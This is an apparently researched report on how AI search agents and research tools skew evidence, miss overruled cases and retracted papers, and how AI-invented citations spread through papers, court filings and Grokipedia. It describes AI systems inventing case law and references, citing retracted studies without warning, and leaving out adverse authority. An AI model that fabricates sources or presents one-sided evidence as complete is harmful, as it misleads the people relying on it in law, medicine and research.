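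They also presented the same pool in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing documents first. An estimate's ranking sensitivity is how much it changes between the two orders. An agent that read every document would have a sensitivity of zero.

The medical test used 200 questions from systematic reviews, with 3,169 studies in total. Two language models each searched for four rounds per question under each of three orderings, for a total of 1,200 runs. A second test ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, 216 times on 36 debatable claims. That test's main results count only the first two documents the agent chose.

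| Estimate | Medical: error | Medical: sensitivity | Debates: error | Debates: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction without reading | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Xiao and colleagues' correction | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

In the debates, the verdict (for, against or neutral) based on the documents read differed from the verdict based on the pool in 49% of runs. That figure is high, but two documents are a tiny sample and the orderings were deliberately extreme. The feedback may be more worrying. Both runs in each pair started with the same query, but by the fourth round they were making different queries in 64% of pairs and had read different sequences of documents in 75%.

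The correction, which they call CESS, works a bit like a pollster giving extra weight to people whom the poll under-represents. Software first predicts the score of every document in the pool. When the agent reads one, CESS compares the prediction with the real score, and gives the difference more weight if the agent was unlikely to pick that document or unlikely to be still searching:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) · Σ_t (Y_t − m_t) / (N · p_t · s_t)

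Here m̄ is the average prediction for the pool, K is the maximum number of rounds, and N is the number of documents. Y_t and m_t are the real and predicted scores of the document read in round t, p_t is the probability of choosing it, and s_t is the probability that the search got that far. Because a few documents that were unlikely to be read can change the result a lot, CESS then moves the result part of the way back towards m̄.

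The study is stronger evidence that the bias exists than that it can be corrected. Compared with averaging the documents read, CESS cut the error by 9% in the medical test and 60% in the debates, and the sensitivity by 39% and 87%. But most of the gain in the debates seems to come from the predictions, which alone were almost as accurate without the agent reading anything. In a further test with up to ten rounds, CESS had an error of 0.310, worse than the 0.279 from giving every claim the average score of earlier claims. CESS also needs a known pool and a log of the agent's probabilities, and commercial systems publish neither.

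If the search cannot reach part of the pool at all, CESS gives a range instead of a single figure. If ρ is the unreachable share and θ₊ is the average of the reachable documents, the true average lies between (1 − ρ)θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ₊ + ρ. If the reachable documents average +0.4 and a quarter of the pool is out of reach, the range is 0.05 to 0.55, so the evidence still favours the claim. If 40% is out of reach, the range is −0.16 to 0.64, and the missing documents could reverse the conclusion. In one simulation where the search could reach only 3.6% of the documents, the range always included the true average but covered 96% of the scale, which made it too wide to be useful.

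Another 4,800 runs compared the agent's choice of documents with random choice, and its decision about when to stop with always stopping after ten rounds. The effect of document choice was fairly consistent when the same question was run again (repeatability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect), but the effect of the stopping decision was not (about 0.10). A user who compares answers from three runs of the same agent may therefore see the same bias in all of them.

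### Missing records and invented ones

An omission is harder to catch than a fabricated citation, the better-known failure of AI systems, because every citation in a one-sided report can be correct. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the decisions, a check anyone with a legal database could have made.

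The tenant has no case name to look up. Someone who already knows the 1974 decision could tell her about it, but the landlord has no reason to. American ethics rules do require the landlord's lawyer to tell the court about a binding decision that goes against the client, but only if the lawyer knows of it. The lawyer may be using the same AI system.

A second model could in principle check the first one's answer for gaps. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the basic skill in *AbsenceBench* by deleting about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, giving models both the original and the shortened version, and asking which lines were missing. They scored the answers by F1, which combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 100. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 70. When they inserted lines instead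 of deleting them, the three models they tried scored at least 86 on code and about 99 on poetry.

A language model may miss a removed line because it works by linking pieces of text to each other, and a gap provides no piece to link to. Scores rose by 36% on average when a visible marker replaced each missing line, which supports this explanation.

Newer models have largely solved the easy parts of the benchmark. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored 99 on poetry and 100 on numbers, after the researchers split the work into batches and repeated the faulty ones. On code it scored 23 or 45, depending on the instructions. It found over 90% of the missing lines but also listed many that weren't missing, giving 13 or 26 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. Claude 4 Sonnet is now an old model, and 2025 models still headed the leaderboard on the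 benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, in June 2026. Today's best models would probably do better.

AbsenceBench is also much easier than checking an answer, because the model has the complete original in front of it and the lines match word for word. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested something closer to real use. They took transcripts of medical consultations and AI-style notes about them, and removed, added or altered one fact in each note. They asked AI reviewers to score the flawed note and a clean copy. The reviewers gave the flawed note a lower score in 79–94% of cases when it had an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for older, smaller models that reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The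 models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries but only 10–38% of the missing ones.

Rewording the instructions made little difference. Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, rather than asking in general whether anything was missing. The best version flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. This is progress, but it still misses most of the incomplete notes. Because the method needs the source material, it can catch a decision that the writing model read and left out, but not one that the search never found.

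Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. But unlike those doctors, who knew what a complete note looks like, the tenant doesn't know what the answer should include.

### What repeated searching recovers

The best reply to this argument is that modern agents search more than once. They reword the question, follow references and look again when something seems incomplete. In the worked example, a second search with an independent 70% chance of finding the decision would raise the success rate at that step from 70% to 91%, and the chance that the decision reaches the tenant from 40% to 52%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the second search is more likely than average to miss a decision that the first one missed.

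There is good evidence that this works for papers, since Sahu and colleagues' multi-step system eventually found over 80% of the papers that human authors had cited. *MAP-Law* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on 50 invented disputes under Chinese labour law. Its agent keeps a checklist of the points that a claim must establish, such as whether an employment relationship existed, and searches until it has support for each. On the 11 hardest cases, a version that followed fixed rules covered none of the points, even after seven rounds. A version that let a language model choose the next step covered 55% of the points after one round and all of them after two, so further rounds only added computation.

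This is a small pilot, and coverage means that the agent found matching material, not that the legal advice was correct. Cheng and colleagues also supplied the checklist. That matters for the tenant because an agent whose checklist included "did the landlord accept rent after the notice?" would very likely find the 1974 decision, while an agent without that item might run twenty searches about notice periods and miss it.

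An agent cannot retrieve a decision that is in none of the collections it can open, however often it searches. If a later decision cites the missing one, the agent may find the citation, and a well-designed agent can then report that it found a reference but no text. The tenant could take that reference to a law library. A decision with badly damaged text is in a similar position, except that an agent may be able to read the page image if the operator kept it. If nothing else in the corpus mentions the decision, the agent cannot tell that it is missing.

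More searching doesn't help with the last step either. An agent that has read 200 passages has to leave out more than one that has read 20, because the tenant probably still wants a three-paragraph answer.

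## Do AI systems notice repeals, overrulings and retractions?

Suppose the search finds the 1974 decision on accepting rent and the tenant cites it in her answer, but this time the state's supreme court had overruled the decision in 1998. Although the case is real and she quotes it correctly, her argument will lose in court, and she would have been better off if the search had missed it.

When a 1998 case overrules a 1974 decision, the text of the 1974 decision stays the same. Amending acts and retraction notices also usually leave the original text unchanged. A system therefore has to find both documents and connect them. The later one may look irrelevant to the question, for example if the 1998 case is about a warehouse lease and mentions the 1974 decision in one paragraph.

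De Martim argues that this kind of error is replacing invented citations. Legal AI systems without retrieval made up cases, while those with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date, incomplete or missing the official acts that give them force.

### Three ways to misread a genuine law

De Martim names each of these errors. "Mereological blindness" is the loss of a statute's part-whole structure, as when software separates the Brazilian sub-item on temples from the clause that exempts them from tax. One test is to ask for every sub-item under a provision. A similarity search that keeps the ten closest passages may miss some of them, while a system that stores the statute's hierarchy can return them all in order.

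"Diachronic blindness" is a system's failure to track how a law changes over time. De Martim's example is a user who asks whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added housing to the social rights in Article 6 only in 2000. Later amendments added food, transport and a basic income. A system with only the current text will wrongly answer yes. A system that has the 1988 original and every amendment as separate documents may do no better, because the language model has to piece together the 1999 version itself.

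"Causal opacity" means losing track of the sequence of official acts behind a rule. For example, De Martim wants an answer about Brazil's presumption of innocence to name each supreme court ruling on it, with its date and effect, so that readers can see which one now applies. An answer could state the current law correctly and still be inadequate if it left out this history, because nobody could check it.

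The paper is theoretical and doesn't compare products. It proposes using conventional, repeatable software to choose the version and trace the chain of acts, and the language model only to interpret the question and write the answer. This seems sensible, but it requires someone to enter all those acts in a database first.

### Two dates for every version

A database that can answer questions about the past needs at least two dates for each version of a rule. Valid time is the period in which the rule has legal effect, and transaction time is when the official system recorded it. They differ when parliament passes a law that takes effect later or applies retroactively.

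Take a fictional tax allowance that parliament has amended twice:

| Version | Allowance | Applies from | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 | 1 January 2015 | 10 December 2014 |
| 2 | €1,200 | 1 January 2020 | 20 December 2019 |
| 3 | €1,500 | 1 January 2021 | 15 May 2021 |

Let T be the date of the events and K the date on which somebody consults the register. The right version is

v(T, K) = the version with the latest start date, among those with start ≤ T and recorded ≤ K

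If a taxpayer asks today what amount applied on 1 March 2020, the answer is €1,200, although the current text has €1,500. For 1 March 2021, the answer today is €1,500, because the second amendment applied retroactively from January. But an accountant who claimed €1,200 on 1 March 2021 made no mistake, because version 3 did not exist until May. Without the recording dates, a system would make that claim look like an error.

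(The formula assumes that each amendment replaces the rule from some date onwards. An amendment that changed only 2017 would also need an end date.)

### Why similarity can't pick the version

A similarity search barely distinguishes the two wordings of section 574b, and the French tax code presents the same problem on a larger scale. Article 219 set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, and the rate fell in steps to 25% in 2022. The article number and most of the surrounding text stayed the same, so a question about the 2018 rate is about equally similar to every version.

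Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 versions of French tax provisions, including some that take effect as late as 2031. They asked eleven language models 209 questions about past or future rates and thresholds. The models averaged 3.0% correct without any documents and 2.7% with a search of only the current code. They reached 98.3% with an index of all the versions and a search that used the date in the question.

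The two low scores largely reflect how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that none of the eleven models had answered from memory in four attempts, and the current text lacked the answer to all but one of them. The 98.3% score is more informative because it shows that a fairly simple design can nearly solve the problem. It is somewhat inflated, though, because about 84% of the questions included the article number, which a tax lawyer might include but most taxpayers would not know. Each question also concerned a single date, so the test doesn't cover comparisons of the law before and after a reform.

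Searching the web is a poor substitute for dated versions. When Prior and colleagues let models search it, the gains were inconsistent, and the models tended to favour newer law on questions about past events. Rerankers may add to this bias. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put made-up publication dates on passages without changing the content, and AI rerankers moved the apparently newer ones up. A preference for recent text helps with most questions, but not with one about the law that applied to a blood test in March 2017.

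### How citators work

Statutes tend to come with dates, but whether a court decision still binds depends on what later judges have written about it, so lawyers check it in a citator. Traditionally, legal editors read each new decision, note which earlier cases it discusses, and record whether it follows, criticises or overrules them. The citator then displays a warning on the cases that were criticised or overruled.

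LexisNexis sells Shepard's, Thomson Reuters sells KeyCite as part of Westlaw, and Bloomberg Law has BCite. All three employ teams of editors, according to *Validate Your Authority* (2026). American courts issue thousands of decisions a day, and *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) attributes the publishers' high prices to the cost of reading them all.

Citators disagree more than their reputation suggests. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 instances where at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled a later case's treatment of an earlier one as negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53. Hellyer counted missing and wrong labels and found failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. These are not error rates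 for citations in general, because the sample left out every case in which no service applied a negative label. Still, a lawyer who pays for one citator can miss a warning that another shows.

Filevine, a legal software company with a competing product to promote, told Ambrogi about the study. Filevine's AI citator lets a lawyer highlight a passage and check whether later courts have undercut that point. This is an improvement on a warning about the entire opinion, because a court may overrule a decision on one issue and leave the rest intact. Filevine's chief executive says the product is at least as good as Shepard's and KeyCite. vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage have also built citators in recent years, using different methods.

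An AI citator depends on a model being able to read a later decision and work out how it affects an earlier one. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests an easy form of this by giving the model the text of an overruling decision and asking it to name the case it overruled. Prior and colleagues cite research on overruling that found models were much more accurate on modern cases than on nineteenth-century ones, and did worse the further apart the two decisions were. If that still holds, AI citators will be weakest on old precedents like the tenant's.

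The Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, is building a free, open-source citator. More than 80 volunteer legal experts helped make its benchmark. The Free Law Project (2025) also added an "Unverifiable" category for cases where the model has too little evidence to decide, which is better than guessing. But the citator was still unfinished in November 2026, when Hicks (2026) listed which tool catches which mistake in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. CourtListener's free lookup can confirm that a case exists. Hicks recommends, for now, checking whether a later court has overturned it with a commercial citator, which the tenant probably doesn't subscribe to.

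### Briefs that rely on decisions a court has set aside

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, tested whether AI systems make this mistake when they write legal briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Harvey's commercial interest is a reason for some caution, though the result is unfavorable to legal AI. Hicks doesn't say how often the error occurred, so the test shows that current models can still make it, but not whether it is common.

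In part of the test, the models searched for cases through CourtListener, which has no working citator yet. A model that found a decision there had to read other cases to learn its later history. The same models might do much better with access to KeyCite or Shepard's.

### Nine AI tools and fifteen retracted papers

A retraction should be easier to detect than an overruling because the journal announces it openly. But journals label retractions in different ways, and old copies stay online in repositories and on personal websites.

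Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent trial, reported in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked every question twice.

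| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Cited in overviews without warning (of 15) | Rating changed when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

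The three tools at the bottom are the ones that companies market to researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these rely on databases that don't sync regularly with sources of retraction notices, while general chatbots search more widely.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer out of five failed the whole set and a vague phrase such as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. The second column may overstate how well the tools did, because a tool that never found a paper got the same credit as one that recognised the retraction and left the paper out. Fifteen papers, 13 of them medical, are too few to rank the tools with confidence. The researchers ran the trial between June and September 2025, on free versions that newer ones have since replaced.

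### Earlier tests, and what changed after them

Tests from earlier in 2025 had even worse results. Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or any other concern. The researchers didn't ask about retraction directly because a normal user wouldn't, Thelwall explained in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

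In June 2025, journalists asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch's manually maintained database. When the journalists repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five. Labenbacher and colleagues used the July version of Consensus, so their figures may predate much of this improvement.

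Better data can fix a lot quickly, but better searching alone may make things worse. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. ChatGPT was also best at identifying which paper a question came from. DeepSeek may have looked safe mainly because it didn't find the papers.

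The problem persists in later models. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a study as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. For a question about TIGIT, a protein that regulates immune responses, it offered a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 for falsified data. Two examples from October 2026 can't show how common the error is, but both retractions were old enough for a routine check to catch.

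### Where the warning gets lost

Models can't be relied on to recall retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly described 82–88% of the papers as not retracted. Their answers often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the abstract, which suggests that they were checking the supplied text rather than recalling anything.

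False alarms were rare in that study, at about 0.1% of answers on unretracted full-text papers. They can be much more common when an author is notorious. In a test covered by Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included retracted and sound work by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions, and papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots caught fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, so they were probably judging partly by the name.

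A tool with web access or a good index can look up a paper's status, but its answer must also include the warning. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, found several tools that left it out in some cases. Scite, a research tool, marked a paper as retracted in its ordinary search results, but its AI assistant summarised the paper without a warning. Undermind mentioned a retraction when its copy of the paper's title included the word "RETRACTED", but missed one when the word was absent. Ai2's tool identified a famous retraction, perhaps because other papers had discussed it, but missed a little-publicised one.

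The chatbots did worst with uploaded files. Tay gave several of them a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across the page and asked for a summary, and they didn't mention the stamp. The models in these tests are old, but a user who uploads an unstamped copy from before the retraction would still get no warning unless the tool looks the paper up.

### Remove the paper or label it?

A tool's operator can remove retracted papers from the index or keep them with a warning. Tay recommends filtering them out by default, as Scopus AI and the Web of Science assistant do. Filtering has the advantage that a language model can't quote a paper it never receives, whereas a warning could be lost in a later step.

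But removing a retracted paper also hides the history of the error. One of Labenbacher's 15 papers is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study, which suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. A parent who has heard about it needs to learn that *The Lancet* retracted it, and why. If the operator has removed both the paper and its retraction notice from a tool, she may find little there about the retraction. A researcher who looks for a removed paper also can't tell whether the operator took it out or never had it.

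Some retracted papers should be replaced with a corrected version instead. Another of the 15 papers, published in 2013, reported a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. It was retracted in 2018 because of flaws in how some participants had been assigned to diets, and a new analysis published in the same journal reached much the same conclusion. A tool that deleted the first version, or labelled it "retracted" without further explanation, could leave a reader thinking that the finding no longer held.

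Labenbacher and colleagues propose that the treatment of retracted papers should depend on the tool's purpose. Research tools should exclude them or clearly flag them, while general chatbots should usually flag them, since people also ask about the history of science. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a scoring system that penalises an AI system for using a retracted paper as support without a warning, but not for discussing it as history. Judging how the paper is used is better than judging by the type of tool, because the same researcher may use one tool both to find evidence and to learn about a past fraud.

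Retrieval systems would probably do best to leave retracted papers out of searches for evidence, tell the user how many were left out, and show them on request with the retraction notice attached. Tay suggests that conventional code, not the language model, should add the word "retracted" to the citation. Both removal and labelling depend on knowing about the retraction. Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags, yet it had cited five of the 21 retracted papers. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, avoids calling even its database comprehensive.

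Legal databases can't remove repealed law as freely, because questions like the one about the blood test depend on it. A retraction for false data works more like the backdated tax amendment. The journal recorded the TIGIT retraction in 2024, but the retraction undermines the finding from its publication in 2015 onward. With a dated label, readers can tell that a scientist who cited the paper in 2020 had no retraction notice to find, unlike one who cites it today.

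## How do omissions and errors spread into the wider record?

People often write from what an AI system tells them. Students use its answers in literature reviews, lawyers use them in briefs, and tenants' groups post them on their websites. If an answer omits a relevant paper, a review based on it probably will too, and the paper gets one citation fewer than it might have. The review then goes online, where other AI systems can search it. Many search tools rank papers partly by citations, so the next search is slightly less likely to find the paper, which makes the next review slightly more likely to omit it.

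Errors can spread by the same route, but they are much easier to study than omissions, which leave nothing to count. Researchers can count invented references, for example, by checking whether each cited work exists.

### Two papers and a hundred reviews

Suppose two equally good papers on the same question have 11 and 10 citations, and 100 new reviews each cite one of them. The expected totals depend on how the writers choose between the two papers.

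| How the authors choose | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past citations | 63 | 58 |
| Half in proportion, half always the first paper | 97 | 24 |
| Always the top search result | 111 | 10 |

In the first row, the chance that an author picks the first paper equals its share of the citations so far. That share starts at 11/21, or 52%, and on average it stays there, so the paper's expected final total is 11 + 100 × 11/21, or about 63. Luck matters enough under this rule that the second paper finishes ahead about 40% of the time. In the last row, the second paper never finishes ahead, although it is just as good and started only one citation behind.

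The lead also gets harder to reverse. At the start, two authors who found the second paper on their own could have put it on top, but after the hundred reviews in the last row, it would take 102 such authors.

People favoured well-cited papers long before AI, and the first row roughly shows this. The last row is exaggerated, because AI tools usually cite many papers per answer and some of those are obscure, as Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found with Asta. Real AI use is probably between the two, but nobody has measured where.

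### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

The evidence on errors is much better. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), hold preprints. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed journal articles, and the researchers sampled 10% of them.

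They searched for each reference's title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some genuine references fail all these checks, for example because the work is obscure or the title is garbled. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the rate of unmatched references with its fairly stable level before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and attributed the excess to language models. They didn't try to decide whether any particular reference was invented.

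| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That is about one reference in 370 in the journal articles and one in 52 on SSRN. Most of the affected papers have only a few invented references, so editors can't solve the problem by rejecting the worst manuscripts.

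Language models are the most likely explanation for the excess over the baseline, because the rate is higher in fields and papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing. The excess could also have other causes, such as authors becoming more careless.

These papers tend to come from newcomers working alone or in small teams. On arXiv, their last-listed authors had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last-listed authors on comparable papers. They have since become much more productive, and the gap had closed by 2025.

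Invented references that name real researchers tend to credit people who are already widely cited. Many name invented authors, but when Zhao and colleagues could match a name on arXiv to a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in real references from the same month and field. The share of male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher.

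Existing checks catch few of these invented references. arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate number of the papers that contain them, but 78.8% of the references still get through. This isn't very surprising, because the moderators' job doesn't include auditing reference lists. Journal reviewers and editors have more opportunity to notice, since they work on each paper for months. Yet when Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

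Google Scholar creates entries from reference lists as well as from publications, so an invented paper can get its own entry once somebody cites it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. An author who looks up a suspicious reference may now find an entry for it and copy the reference into another paper.

This also weakens the audit a little, because its Google Scholar check counted a title as real if several papers had cited it. The most widely cited fake references may therefore have passed as genuine. Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will also learn these references from the papers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

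Software could filter out many invented citations before anybody publishes them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, in which accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. But models are most likely to agree on famous papers, so a filter based on agreement would probably also remove some real but little-known ones.

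### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned them and, as Hicks recounts, wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". But he also attached the text of one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an appendix, which could easily have put it into the legal databases permanently. A watermark on the text told readers not to cite it.

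UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis then both loaded the fake opinion's full text and added links to the cases it cited, some of which led to other fakes. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with a disclaimer and an image of the opinion, whose words people could read but not search. By June 2026, other courts had cited the *Mata* ruling more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, as an example of the danger.

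Record keepers can stop an error from spreading if they know about it early. Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented authorities and try not to link the fake citations to anything. But they don't agree on which decisions those are. By early June, Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-fabricated material. It also includes a few cases where the AI use is only alleged. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

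The number of cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. This seems fair, given that courts hear millions of cases a year. But as UNC Law Library points out, people see only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it. It's also hard to tell from the count whether lawyers are making fewer of the subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case for something it doesn't hold.

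### When the judge's own decision contains the error

In most of these cases the system worked, because an opponent or a judge noticed the fake and the court's decision identifies it as one. An error is more serious when the court adopts it, because the fake is then in an authoritative record.

*Payne v. State* (Land, 2026) describes how errors entered the court record when Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder in Georgia, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to draft a brief opposing her request and did not check the citations. The same prosecutor drafted the order denying the request, and on 12 September 2025 the trial court issued an order largely based on that draft. Nine of the citations that the state supreme court later asked about either didn't exist or didn't support the point they were cited for.

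In May 2026 the supreme court vacated the order, suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and told the trial court to write a new order without help from either side. It did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial. Land complained that the misconduct had diverted the court from the merits of the appeal.

An error in a court's opinion can reach other cases quickly. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion letting shareholders continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and included fake quotes. A lawyer for CorMedix pointed out the errors in a letter to the court on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, lawyers suing a different company had submitted it as authority, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after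 lawyer points out fake quotes*. After opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors, the lawyers who had cited the opinion said they would withdraw their submission.

Neals (2025) later told the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that the court had posted an early draft by mistake. Neals removed the opinion from public view so that nobody would rely on it, and the replacement has a footnote about the withdrawn draft. These steps protect people who read the court's own docket, but a company that copied the opinion during the three weeks it was public has to notice the withdrawal and remove its copy.

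The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) quotes a similar letter from Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi, whose law clerk had used the AI search engine Perplexity to help draft an order. Wingate now requires staff to print and attach every case that a draft cites, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

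Charlotin also lists a Quebec arbitrator's award that a court annulled in April 2026 because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Nobody knows how many such decisions remain undetected. The administrative office of the US federal courts admitted in 2025 that it did not systematically track AI incidents at the national level.

### An encyclopedia that other AI systems cite

An AI system's omissions and errors enter the wider record most directly when AI writes the reference work itself. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and picks their sources. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit.

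*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on 1,000 heavily edited topics in September 2026. A language model sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types of source. News and academic works made up 70% of Wikipedia's citations but only about 41% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to publications from think tanks and campaign groups was 2.7 times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share to user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large. Grokipedia also had fewer citations per 1,000 words, with 22 compared to Wikipedia's 34.

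| Topic | Academic share of citations, Wikipedia | Academic share of citations, Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| History and society | 36% | 14% |
| Science and technology | 35% | 25% |
| Geography | 29% | 12% |
| Culture | 14% | under 5% |

These categories don't rank sources by quality. A government report may well be the best source for a population figure, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues didn't check whether the citations support the text. Heavily edited articles are also likely to be among Wikipedia's best sourced. Still, Grokipedia gives readers far fewer ways to trace a claim about history back to scholarly work.

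Other AI systems have started to repeat Grokipedia's claims. *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) describes tests by The Guardian in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia. *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* (beSpacific) quotes The Verge's report that the marketing company Ahrefs found references to Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%.

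That probably overstates its importance. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations* reports another marketing firm's estimate that Grokipedia made up only 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, although the share was rising. The firms counted different things, and Ahrefs chose its own prompts, which may not resemble what people normally ask. Ahrefs also found about 8,600 Gemini answers that cited Grokipedia but only two from Perplexity, so the amount of recycling depends heavily on the product. All these figures are from early 2026 and predate the current models.

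Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 pairs of articles, in which many of Grokipedia's closely resembled Wikipedia's. A sentence could therefore pass from a Wikipedia editor to Grok and then to ChatGPT, and a user who saw it in both encyclopedias might mistake them for independent sources.

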